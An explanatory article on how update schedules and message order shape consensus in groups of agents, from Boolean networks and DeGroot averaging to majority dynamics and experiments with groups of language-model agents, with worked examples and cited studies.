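# How update scheduling and message ordering shape consensus in groups of agents

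## What is an update schedule, and why can it change what a group decides?

An update schedule is the rule that determines which members of a group revise their answers and when. It matters whenever members take one another's answers into account, as when a committee discusses a verdict or several language models (the programs behind chatbots) discuss a question before giving a joint answer. Even if the members, their starting opinions and the way they respond to each other stay the same, a different schedule can lead the group to a different answer or keep it from reaching one.

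The effect is familiar from the study of Boolean networks, which are collections of units that each hold a 0 or a 1 and influence one another. Biologists use them to model genes that switch each other on and off, usually without knowing the order in which the real genes respond. Demongeot and Sené (2022), in *About block-parallel Boolean networks*, treat it as common knowledge in this field that the timing of updates strongly affects how a network behaves.

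An agent here is anything that holds an answer and can change it, such as a person, a processor, or a language model with its instructions. Its state is what it currently holds, which may be a single digit or a page of reasoning. Its update rule determines its next state from its current one and whatever it sees of the others. The tutorial *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) gives a simple example in which people choose between two messaging technologies, A and B, and want to match their friends. Each friend who shares A with you is worth q, and each friend who shares B is worth 1 − q. If m of your k friends use A, you do best to adopt it once m/k reaches 1 − q. If q is 0.6, that threshold is four friends in ten. The rule doesn't specify when each person reconsiders, so the model also needs an update schedule.

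### Three schedules

Under a synchronous schedule, every agent updates once per round, all at the same time, and each reads only what the others held in the previous round.

Under a sequential schedule, the agents update one at a time, in a fixed or random order, and each sees the updates already made. A round is one full pass through the agents.

Under an asynchronous schedule, agents update at their own times instead of in shared rounds, and they may use delayed or outdated messages. In an email thread, for example, someone might reply at noon to a message from nine o'clock without having seen the correction sent at eleven.

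A block-sequential schedule combines synchronous and sequential updating. Agents within a block update together, and the blocks take turns. The schedule is synchronous if one block contains every agent, and sequential if each block contains only one. Terminology varies, and some papers on Boolean networks use "asynchronous" to mean sequential.

### The smallest example

Take two agents, A holding 1 and B holding 0, with the same update rule: copy the other.

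| Schedule | Start (A, B) | After one round | After two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synchronous | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Sequential, A first | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Sequential, B first | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose agent A holds 1, agent B holds 0, and each copies the other's value when it updates. If they update together, they swap values forever. If they take turns, they agree after the first update, on 0 if A goes first and on 1 if B does. *Complexity of limit-cycle problems in Boolean networks* (Bridoux, Gaze-Maillot and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-unit network of this sort, which has a two-step cycle under synchronous updating and none when the units take turns.

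Updating first is a disadvantage here because A gives up its own answer before B has read it, so B's answer survives. Speaking first has the opposite effect in a meeting where people announce their views in turn, because the first speaker influences those who follow.

According to *Complexity of limit cycles with block-sequential update schedules in conjunctive networks* (2022), any network with a block-sequential schedule behaves the same way as some synchronous network with a different update rule. In the example, updating A first is equivalent to a synchronous rule in which both agents take what B held, and updating B first is equivalent to one in which both take what A held. Choosing an order therefore amounts to changing the rule. Here, it turns a rule that treats both agents equally into one under which a single agent determines the outcome.

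Agents that update one at a time may still never agree, depending on the order in which they update. Suppose there are three agents, where A copies C, B copies A, and C copies B, and A, B and C start at 0, 1, 0. If they update in the order A, B, C, all three hold 0 after one pass. If they update in the order C, B, A, their values become 1, 0, 1 after one pass, return to 0, 1, 0 after the next, and keep alternating.

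A fixed point is a state of the whole group in which every agent's rule leaves its value unchanged. Bridoux and colleagues note that a network has the same fixed points under every block-sequential schedule. If no agent would change its value, the order in which they update makes no difference. For the copying pair, both agents at 0 and both agents at 1 are fixed points in every row of the table. The schedule affects which of them the pair reaches from a given start, and whether it reaches either. Agents who ignore each other end in the same place whatever the order.

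*An Extensive Study of Two-Node McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2024) compared updating together with updating in turn under 39 rules for pairs of simple artificial neurons. In one variant of the model, switching to updating in turn changed the type of long-run behaviour for 10 of the 39 rules, and six of those went from a mixture of cycles and fixed points to fixed points alone. In three other variants, the number of rules that changed was 1, 6 and 4. The paper describes the change as less dramatic than expected. I would not conclude that the schedule matters little, because the count classifies each rule only by which end states exist. The copying pair has the same two fixed points whichever agent goes first, but the two orders lead from the same start to opposite answers.

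Ten agents can take turns in 3,628,800 different orders, and nobody knows a method that quickly determines, for every network, whether any two of its block-sequential schedules behave differently. Earlier work that Bridoux and colleagues cite proved that this problem is NP-complete.

These theorems apply to agents whose next state depends only on the current states. A language-model agent reads a transcript, so the same messages in a different order are a different input. Its replies are also partly random, so it may answer differently when asked again with the same input. For such agents, the theorems are a guide to what can happen but don't guarantee it.

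### Links, updates, arrivals and positions

"Order" and "structure" get used loosely, and four separate things hide behind them.

Links determine which agents may talk to each other. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 papers on multi-agent debate, in which several language models exchange arguments over some rounds before settling on an answer. It calls the links the topology and distinguishes them from the protocol, which covers order and timing. The copying pair shows why this distinction is useful, since its links were identical in all three rows of the table.

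Who updates when is the update schedule.

Message order, meaning when messages arrive, can undo the effect of the schedule. Suppose A starts with 1 and B with 0, and each sends its answer to the other. A updates first, adopts B's 0, and sends B its new answer. If B updates before that message arrives, B copies A's old 1. The agents have swapped answers, as they would have if they had updated at the same time, even though they took turns.

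In a live chat, an agent can post a reply based on an out-of-date conversation. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, built a language-model agent that plays Mafia, a party game of hidden roles, in a live text chat with people. The agent decides when to speak. Once it starts a message, new posts don't change that message, and it waits about one second per word before sending to imitate typing. Its messages averaged just under eleven words, so a typical one was based on the chat as it stood about ten seconds earlier. New messages also arrive while human players are typing their replies.

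Presentation order is the order in which messages appear in the text an agent reads, and it can differ from the order in which they arrive. In an example from Google's *Parallel template workflow agent*, three agents research renewable energy, electric vehicles and carbon capture at the same time, and their results may arrive in any order. The instructions for the agent that merges the results have a fixed slot for each topic, with renewable energy first, so the merging agent reads that summary first even if it arrived last. If a program instead pasted in each result on arrival, presentation order would match arrival order, and the merging agent would read the fastest researcher's summary first.

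### Who sets the schedule

The scheduler is whatever sets the schedule, which can be a program, a network, a moderator, or the time each agent takes to finish. Four kinds of scheduler are common in software for language-model agents.

Some software runs in parallel rounds, which Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution* calls "supersteps". In each superstep, the program collects the waiting messages, runs all components with messages in parallel, waits for them all to finish, and holds any new messages for the next superstep. When every agent has a message waiting, the schedule is synchronous.

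Round-robin turns are the simplest sequential schedule. In Microsoft's group chat, a copywriter agent and a reviewer agent can take turns working on a slogan, and the program sends each reply to all the other agents before the next agent responds.

A language model can instead moderate the same group chat and pick each speaker. Microsoft's example instructs the moderator to start with the researcher and then have the writer put the answer together. The order then depends on a plain-English instruction and on how the moderator interprets the conversation, so what one participant says can change who speaks next.

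Finally, agents can share their results as they finish. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teams of coding agents in which messages reach their recipients automatically, and an agent that stops sends its final answer to the team's lead. Quick agents therefore report first. The lead sometimes starts on the work before slower agents have reported, and Anthropic advises users who see this to tell it to wait.

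Another arrangement, included in AG2's *Orchestration Patterns*, picks speakers at random. Swarms, another framework, has every agent bid to speak each turn with a score between 0 and 1, lowers the bids of recent speakers, and posts only the winner's message. A tie goes to whichever agent comes earlier in the programmer's list, even if the programmer gave no thought to its order. Ties are probably not rare, because language models asked for a score may well give round numbers.

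Motger and colleagues counted 151 debate designs in the papers they reviewed. Agents contributed simultaneously in 47.0% of the designs, sequentially in 42.4%, and in a mix of the two in 8.0%. Researchers who used sequential designs rarely tested different agent orders. When the order is fixed, the results cannot show how much it affected the outcome.

### What a schedule can change

Four outcomes need to be measured separately: whether the group reaches consensus, meaning that all agents hold the same answer; how fast it does so; whether the answer is correct; and how much the decision depends on order when the content stays fixed, which is called order sensitivity. Speed can be measured in rounds or in clock time, and a schedule that needs fewer rounds may still take longer by the clock, because a synchronous round lasts as long as its slowest agent, while in a sequential round the agents'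 times add up. Agreement and speed also don't guarantee correctness. In the copying pair, both sequential orders produce full agreement in a single round, but if 1 is the correct answer, one of them produces agreement on the wrong answer. Measuring only agreement and speed would not reveal this difference.

Herding means that agents move toward what others chose and away from what they would have chosen alone. It can be harmless, or even helpful, if the others are right. An information cascade is a narrower case in which each agent in a sequence rationally ignores its own evidence and copies its predecessors, so later agents get no new evidence. The group can be wrong even though every agent in the cascade reasons correctly. The copying pair is not a cascade, because neither agent has any evidence to ignore.

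An error cascade is the spread of one agent's mistake through the agents that build on its output. For example, one agent might misread a figure in a contract, the next might calculate a payment from it, and a third might write advice based on that payment. No agent in this example gave up a better view under the influence of others. Motger and colleagues consider errors of this kind to be a risk in chains, where each agent builds on the one before.

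Detecting herding requires an independent baseline, meaning the answers the same agents give when none sees the others' answers. Without it, we can't tell whether ten agents agree because each worked out the same answer or because the rest followed the first. The baseline helps less in the contract case, because the agent that wrote the advice never saw the original figure. Asking that agent alone would only show that it had no answer of its own.

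## If agents average their opinions, does the order of updates change the answer?

The order of updates can change the answer. Suppose three agents hold the numbers 0, 0 and 1, and an agent that updates moves to the mean of all three. If they update together, they immediately agree on 1/3. If they take turns in a fixed order, they approach 1/2 when the agent holding 1 goes last and 1/6 when it goes first. The order matters because each update replaces an agent's opinion, and an agent that goes later has had its original opinion included in more of the others' averages.

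### The DeGroot model

The usual model of repeated averaging is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) traces it to applied statistics, where DeGroot proposed it as a way for experts who each hold a probability to reach a common one. Each expert repeatedly revises their probability in light of those held by a few trusted colleagues, without needing to know what the whole panel thinks.

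In symbols, x(t+1) = W x(t), where x(t) lists the opinions after t rounds and W is a matrix whose entry W_ij is the weight agent i gives agent j's opinion. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. All agents update at once, so the schedule is synchronous.

If every agent's opinion can reach every other agent, directly or through intermediaries, the group reaches consensus from any starting opinions if and only if W is aperiodic, according to *Opinion Dynamics* (2025). W is periodic when influence can return to its source only after a multiple of some fixed number of rounds greater than one. The copying pair never settles when both agents update together because each opinion comes back every second round. Having the agent that holds 1 give a tenth of its weight to its own opinion makes W aperiodic, and the pair settles at about 0.53. *From classical to modern opinion dynamics*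 (2019) gives a condition that also covers groups with one-way influence: some power of W must have a column with no zeros. This means that after some number of rounds, at least one agent's starting opinion has reached everybody.

The consensus is a fixed weighted mean of the starting opinions. Each agent j's weight in that mean is its influence π_j, where π_j = Σ_i π_i W_ij and the influences add up to 1. An agent's influence is therefore the total weight that agents give its opinion, with more influential agents counting for more. The weighted sum π·x stays the same from round to round, because π·x(t+1) = π·W x(t) = π·x(t). Once all agents hold the same number c, that sum equals c, so c = Σ π_i x_i(0). If everyone weighs everyone equally, each influence is 1/n and the consensus is the plain mean.

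### Taking turns

Suppose n agents instead update one at a time, repeatedly cycling from 1 to n, with each moving to the current mean of the group. They still reach consensus because each pass shrinks the gap between the highest and lowest opinions by at least a fraction 1/n². But agent i's starting opinion now has weight 2i/(n(n+1)) in the consensus.

To prove this, think of the agents as a queue and number them by their current place in it, with 1 for whoever updates next and n for whoever has just updated. Let

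S = 1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ.

The agent at the head of the queue moves to the mean m and goes to the back, where its place number is n. Everyone else moves up one place. The sum becomes

n·m + 1·x₂ + 2·x₃ + … + (n−1)·xₙ.

The term n·m equals x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, so it adds one copy of every old opinion. This brings the total back to S, so no update changes S. At a consensus c, S = c(1 + 2 + … + n) = c·n(n+1)/2. Dividing the starting value of S by n(n+1)/2 therefore gives c, and the coefficients of the starting opinions are their weights.

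| Schedule for 0, 0 and 1 | Opinions after one pass, in updating order | Consensus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All together | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1/3 |
| Agent holding 1 goes last | 0.33, 0.44, 0.59 | 1/2 |
| Agent holding 1 goes second | 0.33, 0.44, 0.26 | 1/3 |
| Agent holding 1 goes first | 0.33, 0.11, 0.15 | 1/6 |

In a group of n agents, the last to update has n times the weight of the first. With ten agents, the last has 18% of the total weight and the first has 2%. As with the copying pair, the advantage comes from updating late.

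*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the quality of a weighted consensus by its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted, independent opinions that would give an equally reliable answer. This equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the weights above it is 3n(n+1)/(2(2n+1)), so ten agents taking turns are as reliable as 7.9 equally weighted ones, and a large group loses about a quarter of its effective size. That loss is modest if the update order is unrelated to the agents' opinions, but if the two are related, the answer can move a long way. Ten agents split evenly between 0 and 1 end at 0.73 if the agents holding 1 update last and at 0.27 if they update first.

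### Random timing

Agents that update at their own pace don't follow a fixed order. In *The Asynchronous DeGroot Dynamics*, Elboim, Peres and Peretz (2022) gave each agent its own random clock. Whenever an agent's clock rings, it adopts the weighted average of the opinions it reads. If the group is finite and every opinion can reach everyone, the agents reach consensus with probability 1. The value they agree on is random, so the same group starting from the same opinions may reach a different consensus on another run. The copying pair is equally likely to agree on 0 or 1, because whichever agent updates first adopts the other's opinion.

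The expected consensus is the same as under synchronous updates. Elboim and colleagues show that the influence-weighted mean π·x is a martingale, so its expected next value always equals its present value. The actual consensus varies around the expected one depending on the timing of updates. If influence is balanced, meaning π_i W_ij = π_j W_ji for every pair of agents, they show that the variance of the consensus lies between π_min·E and π_max·E, where π_min and π_max are the smallest and largest influence in the group. The quantity E = ½ Σ π_i W_ij (x_i − x_j)² measures how far agents' initial opinions are from those of the agents they read.

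If every agent moves to the mean of the whole group, the two bounds are equal, and the variance of the consensus is the variance of the starting opinions divided by n. For the ten evenly split agents, the consensus therefore has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.16.

The order of updates can matter much less in larger networks, provided that no agent has a large share of the links. When agents average their neighbours' opinions on an undirected network and start between −1 and 1, the variance of the final opinion is at most the largest number of neighbours any agent has, divided by the number of links. This bound is tiny for a large network in which every agent has only a few neighbours. On a star, where the hub is every other agent's only neighbour, the bound is 1, which the variance could not exceed anyway.

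When influence runs only one way, a larger group may not reduce the variance of the consensus at all. Elboim and colleagues describe a ring in which each agent copies the next, with half the ring starting at 0 and the other half at 1. The variance is 1/4 however long the ring is, because the whole group ends at 0 or at 1 with equal probability. Self-confidence reduces the variance here too. If every agent keeps at least a weight δ on its own opinion, the variance is at most π_max/δ times the influence-weighted variance of the starting opinions. For a ring of a hundred agents with the same starting opinions and δ = 1/2, the standard deviation is at most about 0.07.

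Pairwise gossip removes the effect of order on the answer. In the version that Elboim and colleagues attribute to Boyd, Ghosh, Prabhakar and Shah, the schedule picks two linked agents at random and both move to the midpoint of their opinions. If they held a and b, their total is still a + b after the exchange, so the group's total never changes and the only possible consensus is the plain mean. Order affects only how long consensus takes. If just one of the two moves, from a to (a+b)/2, the total shifts by (b−a)/2. Such shifts may cancel over many reruns, but they don't cancel within a single run. Keeping the total fixed also requires both agents to use the same two numbers, which is hard to arrange if one of them replies late.

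All this assumes that agents average with everyone they read. In bounded-confidence models, agents ignore any opinion further than a distance ε from their own, and update order can affect whether they agree at all. *On the Consensus Threshold for the Opinion Dynamics of Krause-Hegselmann* includes simulations of such agents on a star network. When the hub updated first, the chance of complete consensus rose linearly with ε. When the agents updated in random order, the chance followed a curve that reached 1 only as ε approached the full width of the opinion scale.

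### Late messages

Agents may also average opinions that are out of date. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis treated this case in their 1989 textbook *Parallel and Distributed Computation*. Averaging still produces consensus if influence connects the whole group, each agent keeps some weight on its own current opinion, and there is a fixed limit, however long, on how old a message can be and on how long an agent can go without updating.

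Delay can still change the number the agents agree on. Suppose agent A holds 0 and agent B holds 1, and each update moves an agent to the midpoint between its own opinion and the last message it received. A goes first and moves to 1/2. If B reads this new value before updating, and they keep taking turns, they converge on 2/3. If A's message is late and B still reads 0, B also moves to 1/2, and they agree on 1/2 after one update each.

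If message delays have no limit, consensus can fail even though every message eventually arrives. Suppose both agents update several times before either receives the other's new opinion. Each keeps moving toward the other's old opinion, so by the time the messages arrive they have nearly swapped opinions, and the cycle repeats. If they always make three updates between deliveries, the gap between their opinions shrinks by a quarter each time and they end up agreeing. But if they make three updates before the first delivery, four before the next, then five and so on, the gap never falls below 57% of its original size.

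### Agents with an anchor

Averaging groups are sensitive to the order of updates because any opinion is a fixed point once every agent holds it, so a group can settle on many different values. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, avoids this by tying each agent to its starting opinion. At every update, an agent gives weight λ to the average of the opinions it reads and weight 1 − λ to the opinion it began with. If λ is below 1 for every agent, there is exactly one fixed point, and the group approaches it in any order as long as every agent keeps updating.

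With λ = 1/2, the agents starting at 0, 0 and 1 finish at 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 whoever goes first, but they no longer agree. If they all had the same anchor instead of their own starting opinions, the order still wouldn't matter, and they would all end up at the anchor wherever they started.

### Do language models average?

Some groups of language models seem to behave much as if they were averaging their opinions. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of the same model discuss "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds, with each copy starting from a different stance. They scored the tone of every message and looked for the W that best fitted the scores. The sum of the residuals, which would be zero for a perfect fit, was 0.0087 for DeepSeek V3 and 1.1025 for Mistral Large. The DeepSeek figure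 is limited evidence of averaging, because they fitted W to the same discussion it was supposed to explain and prompted the agents to combine the others' messages with their own opinions. Almost any averaging rule will also fit a group that agrees early and then stops changing its opinions.

Predicting the result in advance is a harder test. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues ran groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents for 80 rounds on topics such as bitcoin and veganism. They told the agents how much weight to give themselves and their neighbours, so they knew the intended weight matrix W and could predict how fast the agents would agree. In theory, disagreement halves every ln 2/(−ln|λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the eigenvalue of W with the second-largest absolute value and measures how slowly opinions mix. The observed times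 closely matched this prediction.

The forecast consensus missed the agents' final opinions by 0.32 (root mean square) on a scale from 0 to 1. When Yazici and colleagues sorted the results into for, neutral and against, the forecast was right 32% of the time, about as often as a random guess. Groups that started out in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while discussions of veganism moved toward approval.

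The most likely reason is that language models tend toward a fixed opinion on each topic. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) had 30 agents post one at a time in random order about climate change, vaccines or gun control. They then fitted a mathematical model to the agents' opinions. Including a pull toward one fixed opinion for each language model and topic cut the error in the predicted mean opinion by up to 88%. This pull had a weight of 0.17 to 0.37 per time step, compared with 0.004 to 0.17 for the neighbours. An agent's own starting opinion never had a weight above 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of it. They caution that the pull may partly reflect the prompts or the method of scoring opinions.

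If the fit is roughly right, these groups are close to the shared-anchor case. Order can't change their final opinions, but it can change the opinions they hold if the discussion stops early. With a weight of 0.17 on the favourite answer, up to 57% of the initial distance from it can remain after three steps, but less than 1% after thirty, so order can matter more in short discussions.

Such a pull would also explain why agents leave the range of opinions they started with, which cannot happen under averaging. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three agents in a ring diagnose diseases from symptoms. In one discussion, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's first estimate. Across 90 runs, DeGroot averaging explained only 12% to 30% of the variation in how opinions changed from round to round,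 even when fitted to those same runs. Opinions overshot the starting range by more than 0.10 in 77% of the runs with Llama-3.1-70B and in about a quarter of those with each of the other two models. Adding a hidden anchor clearly improved predictions of unseen runs only for Llama. The fitted pull toward the anchor was about equally strong in all three models, but only Llama's anchors lay far outside the range of starting opinions.

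*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reports 73,080 measurements of single updates in eight small open models, most of them from exchanges with a simulated peer. In 22% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, the model's new confidence in a claim fell outside the range between its earlier confidence and the peer's. Some updates moved away from the peer, which no set of non-negative weights can reproduce. Dhayalkar then ran 640 groups of 12 real agents. DeGroot averaging predicted the next step reasonably well but could get the direction of change wrong over several rounds. On one false claim, it predicted that the agents' confidence would rise, but their confidence correctly fell.

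Averaging also predicts compromise, but Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) found little of it in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*. Their 25 agents began with stances balanced around neutral and discussed contested topics for ten synchronous rounds. In 53 of 108 runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side. The researchers also ran the same agents alone, each rereading only its own earlier text. The groups ended less varied than the solo agents in 98 of the 108 runs, but the solo agents also lost 44% of their variance on average, so social influence does not explain all of the convergence.

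*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) fits a linear averaging model of the Friedkin–Johnsen type to groups choosing cards. The fit is better for the language models' changes of mind than for the humans'. The language models also followed their peers more closely than the humans did.

Agents can fail to reach consensus because they average their neighbours' opinions too faithfully. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Kanna and colleagues (2026) asked 50 agents to estimate the time of day of an event. The agents sat in a ring, and their starting estimates ran once around the clock. In each synchronous round, they saw their nearest neighbours' estimates and were asked to give them half the weight. With gpt-5-mini at its minimal reasoning setting, agents moved only 0.221 of the way toward their neighbours' mean. At the low and medium settings, they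 moved 0.468 and 0.489 of the way, close to the requested half. All 20 panels at these higher settings stayed spread around the whole clock, with each agent's estimate close to its neighbours' but far from those on the other side of the ring.

An agent at six o'clock with neighbours evenly spread on both sides stays there, because their mean is also six o'clock. A clock has no ends, so the pattern can hold, whereas on a number line the agents at the two ends would be pulled inward and the pattern would collapse. When Hirota and colleagues rewired the ring at random but kept the number of peers per agent the same, all 25 panels agreed on a single time. The ordered start favours the spread-out pattern. With shuffled starts, the researchers ran only two panels at a higher setting, and both still ended up spread around the clock.

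This seems to conflict with Dhayalkar's title. In those experiments, changing the network moved a model's final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. The difference is probably due to the questions. Models already have views about whether goldfish have a three-second memory but not about the time of an unspecified event, so the structure of the discussion can affect their answers more in the second case. Update order should also matter more there, but these experiments can't confirm that because they varied models, networks and prompts, not schedules. A direct test would be to ask agents about an invented quantity and check whether the last to update carries n times the weight of the first.

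## When do agents that follow a majority settle, and when do they oscillate?

Agents that must choose between fixed options can't choose a value in between, as averaging agents do. The simplest rule for them is to follow the majority. Suppose every link in a network runs both ways, every agent answers yes or no, and an updating agent adopts the answer that most of its neighbours hold. Suppose also that every agent has an odd number of neighbours, so votes never tie. These agents always settle if they update one at a time, in any order, but if they all update together, they either settle or end up alternating between two states forever.

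### The energy argument

An agent changes its answer only when most of its neighbours disagree with it, so each change resolves more disagreements than it creates. The number of links between disagreeing agents therefore falls by at least one each time, and a network with 150 links allows at most 150 changes. After the last one, the group is at a fixed point, provided that every agent keeps getting turns. Physicists call a quantity that can only fall in this way an energy.

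When agents update together, the count may not fall, because two neighbours who disagree can both switch and still disagree. The copying pair does this forever. Tamuz and Tessler (2018), in *Majority Dynamics and the Retention of Information*, use a different energy for this case, following a technique they credit to Goles and Olivos. It compares each agent's next answer with its neighbours' current ones. If x_i(t) is agent i's answer in round t, then

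E(t) = the number of neighbouring pairs (i, j) with x_i(t+1) ≠ x_j(t),

where each link counts twice, once in each direction.

The energy E(t) is the number of ordered pairs of linked agents (i, j) with x_i(t+1) ≠ x_j(t). Agent i's next answer, x_i(t+1), matches most of its neighbours' current answers, so if its previous answer, x_i(t−1), was different, that answer matches fewer of them. Summed over all agents, this means E(t) is at most the number of pairs with x_i(t−1) ≠ x_j(t). That number equals E(t−1), because links run both ways and i and j can be swapped. So the energy never rises, and it falls in every round in which some agent's next answer differs from its previous one. Because the energy is a count, it can't fall forever. Eventually every agent's next answer equals its previous one, so each agent either keeps its answer or alternates between two answers from round to round.

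Low energy doesn't imply agreement. The copying pair has E = 0 both when the two agree and when they endlessly swap answers. A group that settles can also stay divided. If six agents in a ring each follow the majority among their own vote and their two neighbours' votes, and they start with three yeses in a row followed by three noes, nobody ever changes. Tamuz and Tessler prove a similar result for networks such as grids, where the number of agents at a given distance grows slowly as the distance increases. Once a large enough neighbourhood around an agent shares its answer, that agent never changes again. By contrast, they cite arbitrarily large networks, constructed by Berger, in which a set of 18 agents fixes everyone's final answer under synchronous updating if all 18 start with the same answer. As these networks grow, some of their agents need more and more neighbours.

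The argument also depends on how agents handle tied votes. It holds if an agent keeps its answer in a tie. An agent that flips a coin instead can change its answer without lowering the energy, so the number of changes is no longer limited.

### One-way and unequal influence

The energy argument fails when influence runs only one way. In the earlier ring of three, the values keep alternating if the agents update in the order C, B, A. When C copies B, it removes its disagreement with B but creates one with A, which copies C. The number of agents that disagree with the one they read stays at two, so the updates bring the group no closer to settling. If all three update together, their answers move around the ring and return to their starting positions every three rounds, so the two-round limit on cycle length fails too.

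Agents with two-way links may still never settle if the influence differs by direction. For example, if A copies B while B does the opposite of A, they never settle under either schedule. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect language-model agents to settle when they influence each other about equally, but no guarantee when some are more persuasive or more stubborn than others.

### How long does agreement take?

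To compare speeds fairly in a group of n agents, count n single updates as one round.

Two simple rules show the effect of this conversion. Both assume that any agent can read any other. In the voter model, an updating agent copies one random agent. In 3-majority, it samples three agents and adopts their most common answer. *The Minority Dynamics and the Power of Synchronicity* (Becchetti, Clementi and colleagues, 2023) collects the known consensus times for two opinions. For k opinions, *Asynchronous 3-Majority Dynamics with Many Opinions* (Cooper, Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds for updates in random turns. The synchronous bounds come from *Consensus Time in 3-Majority and 2-Choices Is Determined by the Maximum Initial* (D'Archivio, 2026). The table gives growth rates without constants, and its last row also leaves out logarithmic factors and assumes that all opinions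 start equally common.

| Rule | Synchronous rounds | Single updates in random turns | The same in rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter model | n | n² | n |
| 3-majority, two opinions | log n | n log n | log n |
| 3-majority, k opinions | k or √n, whichever is smaller | kn or n^1.5, whichever is smaller | k or √n, whichever is smaller |

Measured in the same units, the time to reach consensus grows at the same rate under both schedules. The choice of rule matters far more, because sampling three agents instead of one cuts that time from about n rounds to about log n.

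Growth rates leave out constant factors, which can favour either schedule. For a large voter model of n agents that starts evenly split, a standard approximation from population genetics gives about 1.39n rounds to consensus if everyone updates together and 0.69n if agents update in random turns, counting n single updates as one round. If a share p of the agents say yes, one round changes that share with a variance of p(1 − p)/n under synchronous updating and about twice that under random turns, so the share reaches 0 or 1 sooner under random turns. With 1,000 agents, synchronous updating takes roughly 1,390 rounds, while random turns take 693,000 single updates, or 693 rounds. Random turns therefore need half as many rounds, although they need about 500 times as many steps if each synchronous round counts as one step.

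D'Archivio's result also shows that the time synchronous 3-majority takes to reach agreement depends on m₀, the share of agents that start with the most common opinion. Agreement takes about 1/m₀ or √n rounds, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. How the other agents divide among the remaining opinions doesn't affect this rate.

D'Archivio expects the conversion to hold for processes that fluctuate less than the voter model, but notes that it fails for some that fluctuate more. Cooper and colleagues point out that there is no known general method for turning a result about one schedule into a result about the other.

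### Rules whose outcome depends on the schedule

The minority rule is an exception to this pattern. An updating agent reads a sample of the others and adopts the less common answer, or the shared answer if the sample is unanimous. Suppose five agents each read the whole group, and three say no and two say yes. If they update together, all five see that yes is in the minority and adopt it, so they agree after one round. If they take turns, the first no-sayer to update switches to yes. No is then the minority answer, so the next yes-sayer to update switches to no. This cycle repeats, so the group stays split three to two forever.

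With random samples, agents that take turns updating can reach agreement by luck, but Becchetti and colleagues prove that the expected time grows exponentially with the number of agents. Under synchronous updating, the expected time grows only as log n if each agent samples between 185√(n log n) others and half the group. A sample can meet both limits only in groups of at least about two million, where each agent would read about a million others, so the theorem doesn't apply to any realistic panel. The group of five still shows why the two schedules differ. When agents correct an imbalance one at a time, the group stays balanced, but when they all correct it at once, they overshoot.

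Overshooting can help to spread a correct answer, for example if one of n agents knows the truth and never changes its answer, but the others can't tell which agent it is. When all the others agree on the wrong answer, the informed agent is the minority, so any agent that samples it adopts its answer. Becchetti and colleagues prove that if all agents update at once, following the minority in their samples spreads the right answer within about log² n rounds. If randomly chosen agents update one at a time, any rule that uses only the current answers needs at least about n² single updates, or n rounds, even if each updating agent sees everyone's answer.

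In a less extreme case, agents choose among ordered options. In *Ordinal Hegselmann-Krause Systems*, Koglin, Lindner and colleagues (2026) study bounded-confidence agents that adopt an existing opinion close to their own, such as the median or the highest, instead of averaging. Their results depend on the chosen opinion's rank, counted from the top, staying the same or moving down by one when one more opinion comes within range. The median, the maximum and the k-th highest all meet this condition. A rule that picks the highest of four opinions but the third-highest of five does not, because the rank moves down by two.

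Rules that meet the condition settle under both schedules. Synchronous groups need at most n − 1 rounds. Groups that take turns need at most on the order of n⁴ single updates under the worst sequence, or n³ for the median. Koglin and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers directly, because a synchronous step can contain between one and n updates. Counted as single updates, n − 1 rounds contain at most n(n − 1), which is below n³. However, an upper limit of n³ doesn't prove that any group takes that long.

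When a rule breaks the condition, the schedule can determine whether agents settle at all. Koglin and colleagues construct groups that never converge under synchronous updating. If the agents take turns instead, there is always an order in which they settle within (n − 1)(ℓ − 1) updates, where n is the number of agents and ℓ is the number of different opinions at the start. Ten agents with ten different opinions need at most 81 updates in such an order. But other orders can cycle forever, and choosing the next agent at random can take exponentially many updates.

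### Is the pattern a product of the simulation?

A similar problem arose in biology in the early 1990s. Martin Nowak and Robert May had simulated players on a grid in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. All players updated at the same time, each copying the most successful strategy nearby. Cooperators and defectors coexisted in constantly changing patterns, which suggested that cooperation could survive simply because players had fixed neighbours.

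Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that the synchronous schedule could have produced this result. When they let players update at different times, defection took over the grid. They concluded that results about territory and cooperation can differ greatly between simulations in discrete and continuous time. Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994, in *Spatial Games and the Maintenance of Cooperation*, that cooperators also survive in continuous time for a range of payoffs. The two findings are compatible because cooperation on a grid depended on the schedule at some payoffs, but not in general.

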